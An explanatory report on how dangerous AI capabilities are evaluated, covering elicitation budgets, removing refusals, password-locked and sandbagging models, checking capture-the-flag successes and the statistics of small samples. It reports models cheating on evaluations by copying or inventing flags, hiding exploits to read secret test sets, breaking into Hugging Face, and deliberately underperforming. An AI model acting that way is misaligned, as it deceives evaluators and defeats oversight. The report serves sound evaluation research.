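Irregular proposes cost per success as another guide to the budget. This is the total spent on all runs divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise as runs that have already gone wrong use up more tokens. The budget at the lowest point gives the lowest cost per success, but it isn't the limit of the model's ability. An attacker who badly wants to get into one particular network may be willing to spend much more.

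An evaluator can also let a model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run, and in one version of the test the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The higher figure applies to an attacker only if they would get similar feedback, which hackers usually do but novices in a laboratory may not. Even the gain without feedback overstates what a user would get, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, while a user would still have to pick out the right one.

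The number of attempts needed also varies. Three submissions produced 90% of the gain on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, whereas Humanity's Last Exam needed about twelve. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve three quarters of them at least once. They consider this feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code offline, but think it would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

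### Refusals

Extra tokens and attempts do little for a model that refuses the task. Experts score about 20% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, so its score didn't measure its knowledge. OpenAI then trained a version with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero. After this and further training in biology, the model scored higher than the experts.

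*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) separates willingness from skill by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate comes from openly harmful requests, and the accuracy from a test of related knowledge. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, its effective dangerous capability is the product of the two, 3.5%. If someone removes its refusals and it then complies with 95% of requests, the product rises to 66.5%, although the model has learned nothing. The toolkit calls the difference the safety gap. The product helps compare a release with safeguards to one without them, but the 70% accuracy is the better measure of capability alone.

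Outside evaluators usually don't have the weights, so they have to ask the developer for a version without refusal training or make do with jailbreaks. They can stop trying to reduce refusals once these have almost disappeared, provided the model's other skills are intact. OpenAI used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to check whether those skills were intact. Refusals don't explain every low score, though. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused, so there were no refusals to train away.

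### Fine-tuning and password-locked models

Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular kind of task, goes further than any prompt because it changes the model itself. It is also expensive, and Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with specialist staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises and tested it on others they had held back. Its scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain. Without hints, it scored zero on the simulated networks both before and after the training. They also tried training on another model's successful runs and having the model choose among several possible next actions, but neither raised scores by more than four percentage points.

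The failure of several methods in a row is some evidence that little hidden skill remained. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. An evaluator then can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the training was poor, because nobody knows the model's true ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by building models with hidden skills. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured the model's full performance with the password, then tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password, as an evaluator who didn't know it would have to. They did this for writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions, with models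 of about seven billion parameters, which were small even then.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked surprisingly well. When the answer was a long text, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and usually did so even when each area had its own password.

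Poor examples worked less well. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples they added. This is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, because a model may be better at a task than anyone who could write the examples.

Evaluators who lack good examples to train on can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell which of the model's attempts succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance in coding this way. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely found a correct solution, which left training little to reinforce. An evaluator trying to elicit a hacking skill that the model rarely shows can have the same problem.

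Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that skills hidden by their locks may be easier to recover than skills hidden in other ways. In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It compares several ways of recovering a suppressed skill in the base version of the Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers suppressed the skill in some models with password locks and in others with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce unwanted output. The numbers below are the models' accuracies, in percent.

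| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Intervening on attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

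No method was best on all four models. On both locked models, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning, although fine-tuning is the more powerful method in principle. An evaluator who had fine-tuned these models without first trying examples in the prompt would have missed much of their skill. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between repetitions, so one failed training run is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

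### Deliberate underperformance

A password lock imitates underperformance that could arise in a model without anyone building it in. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite experiments in which models lowered their performance to resemble weaker systems, and others in which models schemed in scenarios built to test for scheming. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, an ability a model would need to underperform only in tests.

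If a model may be underperforming deliberately, its failure at a task doesn't show that it is unable to do it. More runs don't solve this problem, because the model can hold back in every one. Consistent results don't solve it either, because a model imitating a weaker one may fail in a very stable pattern, which some definitions would count as good evidence about its capability. A success still shows capability if the evaluator has verified it, for example by checking that the model did break into a network.

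Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests, and another team had to find out which. The second team classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two after it was also allowed to train the models. Fine-tuning on a correct answer from the same test worked best, and a single example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Training against refusals and training on examples from other tests didn't work.

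The same treatment sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. This matters less for judging danger, because an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. A more serious limitation is that the method needs a correct example of the task being tested. It also hasn't been shown to work on models that choose to underperform without being trained to.

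### When elicitation supplies the skill

Elicitation can also go too far by teaching the model the skill or solving part of the task for it. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating French to English. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to test whether it can translate, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is unfair because it provides what the test is supposed to measure. Similarly, if a model needs hints to get through a simulated network, its success shows that it can carry out the attack once someone has worked out the difficult parts.

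Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether a capability was elicited or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that knowing the type of training isn't enough. Good enough examples can give a model behaviour that it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Knowing the score before training isn't enough either, since a model with a hidden skill can start from the same score as a model without it.

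Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much the model absorbs from the training examples. Before training on each example, they record the model's loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is a number of bits. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

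EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trained on it, and L is the finished model's average loss.

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both finish with a loss of 0.1 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 93%. One reaches this level after five examples, so it has absorbed about 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The other improves steadily over a thousand examples, so its loss averages 0.45 bits above the final level and it has absorbed about 450 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, while the second probably learned it from the examples.

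Fast improvement from a few examples suggests that a model already had a skill, but doesn't prove it. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can sometimes determine much of the rule behind the answers, so a model may learn something new very quickly. Slow improvement doesn't show that a skill was absent either, since the hidden multiple-choice skill took hundreds of examples to unlock. Early gains may also come from learning the answer format, which reveals little about whether the model had the skill.

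Whether teaching the model counts as an error depends on the attacker. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker with enough money can teach the model too, so OpenAI was right to include what training could add. If the attacker is an amateur using a chatbot, a skill that appears only after a million dollars' worth of training is little evidence of a threat. Between these cases, it matters how much training the skill requires. Donoway and colleagues note that bringing out a hidden skill may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources could do it.

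Evaluators have to keep the tasks they use for elicitation separate from those they use for the final score. Otherwise, a higher score may only reflect a prompt or training fitted to those particular tasks. Wallace and colleagues reported no high-school or college-level scores for the model they had trained to hack because its training set included exercises from those levels.

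## Checking that a success is real and belongs to the model

With better elicitation, a model sometimes succeeds at a task it had always failed. One success can support the claim that a model can do something, so a false one can be very misleading. The model may have guessed the answer or remembered it from its training data. The task or the scoring software may be faulty, the model may have completed the task without using the skill that the evaluators meant to test, or a person may have supplied the crucial step. Even a real success may be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

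### Reading the log of the run

The scoring software for a capture-the-flag task checks only whether the model submitted the right string, called the flag. To find out how the model got it, an evaluator has to read the log, which records the model's commands and the replies to them. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 exercises. In each log they found the flag's first appearance, noted its source, and checked whether the model had attacked the target before that point.

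The flag turned up in 1,056 runs. In 72.9% of these, the model had attacked the target first. In another 10.9%, it had worked out the flag by reasoning, without carrying out the attack, and human reviewers confirmed the reasoning. The other 16.2% showed neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning. Careless task design caused most of the false successes, since the task exposed the flag in 151 runs. The model remembered the flag or looked it up in 17 runs, and reviewers found only one lucky guess.

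In two of these runs, the model never reached its target. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and run it, but the download failed. The model then described the exercise as well known and produced the flag anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and found a write-up that explained the attack and included the flag. It carried out none of the steps. A scorer that only compares strings would count both runs as successes.

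Web access makes such shortcuts easier. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that adding web search to an agent raised its success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. One agent installed a public software package that contained all the benchmark's answers. Cutting off the internet prevents this, but a model can still use answers it remembers. New exercises help with that problem. According to Milner and colleagues, *CTFusion* also found that agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of exercises and 6.3% in live competitions, although the live exercises may simply have been harder.

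Long logs are difficult to check. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 exercises from Cybench, a public benchmark, and used another language model to look for cheating. This judge missed signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider whatever the program found, and left the unresolved cases to a person. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, counting any pass in which the model tried to cheat, even if that was not how it got the flag.

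Searching for suspicious commands isn't enough by itself to identify false successes. Milner and colleagues ran a keyword search on the commands that had produced flags, and it marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags but also 28.2% of those that followed a real attack. The command `strings`, for example, prints the readable text inside a program, which can be part of a proper analysis or can just print a flag that someone left there.

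The log should also include everything people told the model. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a run in which the user named the two weaknesses the agent was supposed to find. The paper treats such runs as invalid even when the flag is correct, because nobody can tell which steps the agent discovered. It also rejects scripts that go through a plausible analysis and then print a flag the script's author typed in.

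Scoring errors are a greater problem when there is no flag to check the answer against. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, made 225 attempts to get Claude Sonnet 4 to help with explosives, phishing and hacking. GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted 90 of them as successes. One of the researchers then read all 90 responses and found no usable harmful content in any. The judge had often counted a neatly structured refusal as a success. Three automated graders using a published rubric put the harmful share between 1.9% and 11.6%, partly because the rubric also counts partial compliance. Biology tests that ask for long written answers can be mis-scored in the same way, so someone who knows the subject should read any answer that a claim depends on.

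### Changing the task

A log can show that the model ran an attack before it had the flag, but the model may have remembered the attack. Evaluators can test for this by changing the task. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" seems to be adding. But it would give the same answer if the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question, and it might if the prompt had asked for a random number between 50 and 60. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by making two small changes to the question.

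| What the model is doing | "What is 24 + 34?" | "What is 23 plus 34?" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 58 | 57 |
| Repeating 57 as instructed | 57 | 57 |
| Picking a random number | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |

Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test checks whether a model is trying to add, in their sense of "trying". If the problem is 23 + 34, the model's answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when a word replaces the plus sign, because only the first change matters to addition. A model can pass this test while getting its sums wrong, so an evaluator who wants to confirm a success should also check that the model's new answer is 58.

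The same test works for a break-in. In an invented online shop, the search box pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, so an attacker can type a database command instead of a product name and the database will execute it. The flag is in a table of customer records that the site never displays. A model has retrieved it once, and the evaluators don't know how. They make four changes, each to a fresh copy of the original shop: they replace the flag with a new random string, rename the pages and tables, move the weakness from the search box to the login form, and repair the weakness so that the database treats the visitor's text only as text.

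| How the model got the flag | New flag | New names | Weakness moved | Weakness repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out the attack | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds with a changed attack | Fails |
| Repeated a published attack on this shop | Succeeds | May fail | Fails | Fails |
| Remembered the flag | Fails | May succeed | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Found the flag in a stray file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
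| The scorer accepts any answer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

No single change to the task can distinguish between all the explanations for a success. Changing the flag shows whether the model remembered the old one, but not whether it copied the attack. Repairing the weakness is the most useful change, because the model should then fail. If it still succeeds, the evaluators should read the log before they call it cheating, since the model may have found a second, real weakness that they overlooked.

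One failure against the repaired shop means little, because a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten would fail seven times in ten even against the original. Nine failures in a row would be much better evidence, because such a model would fail that often only about 4% of the time if the repair made no difference. Another method, which takes less compute, is to replay the commands from the successful run without the model. If they retrieve the flag from the original shop but not from the repaired one, the success depended on the weakness, although the model may still have remembered the commands.

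In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made irrelevant changes to 16 real exercises written in Python. They generated up to 23 variants of each exercise, all keeping the original's weakness, and tested 13 model configurations. The average score stayed at 81% or higher when they added one kind of useless code, with or without renaming everything. It fell to 64% when they added four kinds at once, and to 28% when they ran the original code through a program that scrambles it.

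The small effect of renaming suggests that the models weren't just recognising familiar names. The drop after scrambling could come from the extra work of unscrambling the code, so it doesn't show that the models had memorised the originals. The researchers also limited each run to 200,000 tokens, far below the budgets at which AISI saw late successes. A change that keeps the weakness is therefore a fair test of memory only if it doesn't make the task much harder. The researchers kept the weakness in every variant, so they didn't test whether success would disappear without it.

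Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some skills, such as translation, almost any change to the text affects the right answer, so there are few irrelevant changes to test with. It can also be unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer. And behaviour alone can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same results. This last problem matters to philosophers who ask whether a model really understands language, but not to a company whose network has been attacked, since the damage is the same either way.

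### The look-up table

A sceptic can object that no amount of successful testing proves a capability beyond the test itself without some further assumption. A program that consists only of a table of the right answers to a test would get full marks on it and fail every other question. If a capable model produced identical results, an evaluator couldn't tell from the results alone which of the two they had.

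This is logically correct, and it applies equally to people. A driving examiner who has watched someone park successfully ten times can't deduce that they will manage the eleventh. The examiner assumes that the candidate's skill explains the ten successes, and that the next parking space won't differ in any way that matters. Evaluators need the same two assumptions about a model, and they can test the first.

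A lookup table can contain only answers that existed when it was filled in. If the evaluators write a new exercise after the model's training has ended, keep it private and generate a random flag at the start of each run, the table can't contain the flag, though it could still contain the attack. If they also vary 20 features of the exercise, with two options for each, there are 2²⁰ or about a million versions, and a table that covers only a small fraction of them is very unlikely to include one chosen at random. In a long attack, the table would also need an entry for every reply the target might give. A program that succeeds on such tasks might still be a table in principle, but a general method for finding weaknesses is a far better explanation.

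The second assumption is harder to support, because real targets differ from exercises in ways that nobody has listed. Testing a model on new variants of an online shop doesn't show what it would do against a bank. The conclusion should therefore cover only targets that share the features of the test targets that affect the attack.

A model that has only memorised its answers can still be dangerous. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin, who has memorised which vases are forgeries, could earn his living at an auction house that only shows him vases he has memorised. Similarly, one memorised attack on widely used software can be dangerous even if the model can't find any new weaknesses. But if the attack is already public, the model may give its users little that a web search wouldn't.

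### How much one success proves

Some doubt will remain even after these checks, and a calculation can show how much it matters. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 10% chance of having a certain capability before testing it. A model that has the capability succeeds in 30% of runs. A model that lacks it appears to succeed in 1% of runs (the false-positive rate), through a leaked answer, a scoring error or some other fault.

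Imagine 1,000 such models, each making one run. The 100 capable ones produce 30 successes, and the other 900 produce 9 false ones. Of the 39 apparent successes, 30 are real, or about 77%. The same calculation in odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (0.10/0.90) × (0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.3,

and odds of 3.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 77%. The likelihood ratio, 0.30/0.01 = 30, measures the strength of the evidence. One success has raised the probability from 10% to 77%, although a capable model would fail most of the time.

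Other kinds of test give very different ratios. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A capable model that answers correctly without guessing in 30% of runs and guesses in the rest is right 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5% of the time. A random 32-character flag, with 16 possible symbols for each character, is practically impossible to guess. The table starts from a probability of 10% in each case.

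| Test | Capable model succeeds | Model without the skill appears to succeed | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |
| Four-option question | 47.5% | 25% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Random flag, if guessing were the only risk | 30% | About 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | About 10³⁸ | Practically 100% |
| Random flag, with a fault in one run in a thousand | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 97% |

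One right answer to the multiple-choice question is weak evidence. Even if a capable model always knew the answer, the likelihood ratio would be only 4, and the probability that the model has the capability would be 31%. A model has almost no chance of guessing a random flag, so the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on leaks and faults. Making the flag longer therefore doesn't help, but reading the log to check for these problems can help a lot.

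Nobody knows the false-positive rate exactly. Milner and colleagues' 16.2% is the share of recovered flags without support, not the false-positive rate. In the first example, the false-positive rate is 1%, but 9 of the 39 successes (23%) are false because most of the models lack the capability. Evaluators could estimate the false-positive rate by running models on copies of the tasks with the weakness repaired. Any success on these copies must be false unless it comes from a real weakness that was overlooked.

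The starting probability also matters. With a ratio of 30, one success raises a probability of 1% to only 23% but a probability of 50% to 97%, so two evaluators who agree about the test can still disagree about the model.

The calculation also assumes a single run. If an evaluator makes 100 runs and reports only that one succeeded, a model without the skill has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, assuming that faults occur independently in each run. Faults are often not independent. If the flag is in a readable file, it will be there in every run, so five successes may be no better evidence than one. A second success adds the most evidence when the evaluators have changed the task after the first.

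### What to do with runs in which the model cheated

A cheated success isn't evidence that the model has the skill or that it lacks it. In the tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 exercises when its instructions didn't forbid cheating, but it cheated in 11 of those passes. When its instructions told it to solve the exercises legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. Counting the 11 cheated passes as failures would have put its success rate at 35%, far below the 87% it achieved legitimately when instructed to.

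The best response is to close the shortcut and run the task again. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their sternest instructions reduced the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models still cheated, switching from web searches to looking for flags in the test software. The researchers recommend isolating the test environment and using unpublished exercises.

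METR ran into this problem on a larger scale in June 2026, while measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

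| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which probably gives too low a figure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust. To conclude that the model was not far ahead of others, it relied on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review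 didn't change its conclusions.

Whether cheating counts against a success depends on the claim being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's tricks are evidence that it can find and exploit weaknesses in a test system, which is close to what a hacking evaluation tries to measure, but not that it can write the software METR asked for. AISI classifies behaviour in its cyber tests as cheating when a model leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, but an attacker has no such limits. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, they failed the exercise its designers intended but showed that they could attack a real company. An evaluator should exclude such a run from the exercise's success rate and report it separately.

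The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined for cheating attempted it. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results include no successes achieved by cheating, but no evaluator can rule out cheating it failed to detect.

### Whose capability it is

A success can be real even if the model contributed little to it. Riegler and colleagues built a system for finding security weaknesses around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They tested it on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine weaknesses. The system searched the code for patterns that often indicate a weakness, ran the program on inputs that the researchers had written to make it crash, and used a standard tool to detect memory errors. It found all nine weaknesses in about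 four minutes.

The researchers then switched off the handcrafted parts: the search patterns, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the labels on the findings. The model now had to point to a faulty line or write an input that crashed the program. It pointed to two of the nine weaknesses and correctly named the type of one. None of its inputs caused a crash, and some were placeholder text. Its score was 2 out of 9 or 0 out of 9, depending on whether a correct line number was enough. In the full system, the model had received credit for finding one weakness, a password written into the code, but another component had found it too.

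The study used one small program, and the researchers had improved the system through five versions against the same nine weaknesses, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software. With the same settings, the model could identify none of the weaknesses in one run and four in another. An early version of the scoring software also gave a false score of 100% because it read the names of the weaknesses from comments in the program. Still, none of this accounts for the gap between nine weaknesses found and zero with the same model and the same target.

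Riegler and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their results don't show that scaffolds always account for most of a success, and they don't claim this. They also cite a study in which one fixed, much stronger model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. That large difference doesn't mean the scaffold could have passed the tasks with a weak model.

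To divide the credit between the model and the scaffold, an evaluator needs to know how well each does alone. If the scaffold alone finds all nine weaknesses, the model added nothing. If neither finds any alone but together they find nine, the capability belongs to the combination, and any division of the credit is arbitrary. Riegler and colleagues tested the model without the handcrafted parts. They didn't report testing those parts without the model, but their breakdown suggests that such a test would have found most of the nine.

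This still leaves open what "the model" includes. Harding and Sharadin propose a "fixed point" rule, under which it makes sense to treat a component of the set-up as part of the model if evaluators keep it the same in every evaluation. A component they vary is a background condition. Even the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, counts as a background condition for Harding and Sharadin, because researchers have sometimes improved a model's results by changing it. By this rule, the handcrafted parts in the laptop study don't belong to the model, since the researchers switched them on and off. But Harding and Sharadin also allow very complex scaffolds to count as new models, so the full system might be a new model that found nine weaknesses, even though what the small model can do hasn't changed.

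Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a different model, so a success after fine-tuning belongs to the new model. If very little training was enough, the success is still indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. If a prompt contains the answer, the best explanation of a correct output is that the model is repeating what it read. Their conditional analysis excludes such a success because the model wasn't trying to do the task.

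Harding and Sharadin call the choice of boundary largely a convention. Theirs depends on evaluators' habits, which is a drawback for danger testing because a claim about danger should hold fixed only what an attacker can't change. If every evaluator used the same basic scaffold, the rule would make that scaffold part of the model, and an attacker who built a better one would seem to have a different, untested model.

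How much the model contributed to a success also affects which safeguards would help. If the handcrafted parts of a system find the weaknesses by themselves, withholding the model won't stop anyone who has those parts. If those parts are useless without a strong model, restricting access to the model removes the danger for as long as attackers can't get another one as good. A government can't tell which is the case if an evaluator reports only the combined score of nine out of nine.

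## Estimating a success rate from a few runs

Once evaluators have checked that a model's successes are real, they can count them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in six of ten. Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rates were 30% and 60%, or that the model had become twice as good.

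### What three successes in ten can mean

The true success rate is the share of runs that a model would complete if evaluators could repeat the test indefinitely. Suppose that each run succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes in n runs is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

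where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. There are 120 ways to place three successes among ten runs, so a model with a true rate of 30% gets exactly three with probability 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 27%. It gets one success or none about 15% of the time, and five or more about as often.

A confidence interval reverses this calculation by giving the range of true rates under which the observed result would not be too surprising. If a model's true rate were 6.7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and if the rate were 65.2%, it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for three successes in ten runs is therefore about 7% to 65%.

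| Result | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

AISI's April result is hard to reconcile with a true success rate below 7%, but it doesn't show that the model usually fails, since the interval extends well above 50%. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many runs.

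Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). For three successes in ten runs, it gives an interval from 2% to 58%, which is somewhat inaccurate. For twelve successes in twelve runs, the interval has zero width at 100%, which wrongly implies that another dozen runs could not include a failure. With so few runs, evaluators should use the exact calculation.

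AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a harder range, Zero Energy, whose designers planted no route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that ran to the end, but an infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. Leaving that run out gives an interval from 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra's success rate, while counting it as a failure lowers the bottom of the interval to 62%.

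Leaving out an interrupted run is fair if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. But longer runs are more likely to be hit by an outage, and slow runs may be the ones going badly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs they excluded and how far each had got.

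Evaluators should also decide on the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who keeps going until the model succeeds will always have a success to report, and the observed rate will tend to be too high. If the true rate is 10%, for example, one in ten such series will end after the first run with an observed rate of 100%.

### Comparing two models

The intervals for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview overlap, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether their true rates differ. Fisher's exact test addresses the question directly. Suppose that the checkpoints were equally good. Between them they had nine successes in twenty runs, and chance alone decided which runs those were. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of twenty. In 105,840 of them, one checkpoint gets four successes and the other five, which is the most even split possible. All the others are at least as uneven as AISI's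 result, so

p = 1 − 105,840/167,960 ≈ 0.37.

Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large or larger 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Because the earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs, the newer one would have needed to succeed in nine of ten for the difference to be significant.

However, a p of 0.37 doesn't mean there is a 37% chance that the checkpoints are equally good. If every success rate was considered equally likely for each checkpoint beforehand, independently of the other, the probability that the newer one is better is now about 90%. The test also had little chance of detecting an improvement, since even if the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a decline of about 12 percentage points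 to an improvement of about 60.

Other evidence makes an improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, combining the two comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.07. AISI had only these two ranges at the time, so it could not have picked two favourable results from a long list. Developers also usually release later checkpoints because they expect them to be better. Together, these are good reasons to believe that the newer checkpoint is stronger, but they give little indication of how much stronger.

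Small differences between models deserve more suspicion. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. AISI's post in May put GPT-5.5 at three of ten as well. Two of ten and three of ten differ by a single success, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, so these results are not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

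A few runs are enough to detect a very large difference in success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Even if AISI had given it only three attempts, three failures against twelve successes for GPT-6.2 Astra would give a p-value of about 0.002.

A claim that two models perform equally well also requires precise estimates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls performance on its evasion tests "essentially unchanged" because GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If these scores came from 100 independent runs per model, the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 13 points against it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wants researchers to state how precisely their tests can compare models, which the difference between two scores doesn't show.

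### Partial progress

Counting only completed attacks discards information about partial progress. A run that fails at step 31 counts as zero, the same as one that fails at step 3. In April, AISI also reported the average number of steps completed over ten runs, which was 22 out of 32 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview finished the range three times and Opus 4.6 never did, but that difference gives a p-value of 0.21. The six-step gap in the averages looks like much stronger evidence that the models differ.

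Most of that gap comes from the same three completed runs, though. Ten runs with an average of 22 steps make 220 steps in all, and the completed runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged

(220 − 96)/7 ≈ 17.7 steps,

which is less than two steps more than Opus 4.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because it sets that model's seven worst runs against all ten of its rival's. Still, anyone who cites both the three completions and the higher average is largely citing the same fact twice.

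The same average can also describe very different models. In an invented example, Model C stops at step 22 in all ten runs, while Model D completes the attack in five runs and stops at step 12 in the other five. Both average 22 steps, but only Model D ever takes over the network. The Decoder's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 "nearly complete" the simulation could mean that most runs finish or that all of them stop just short.

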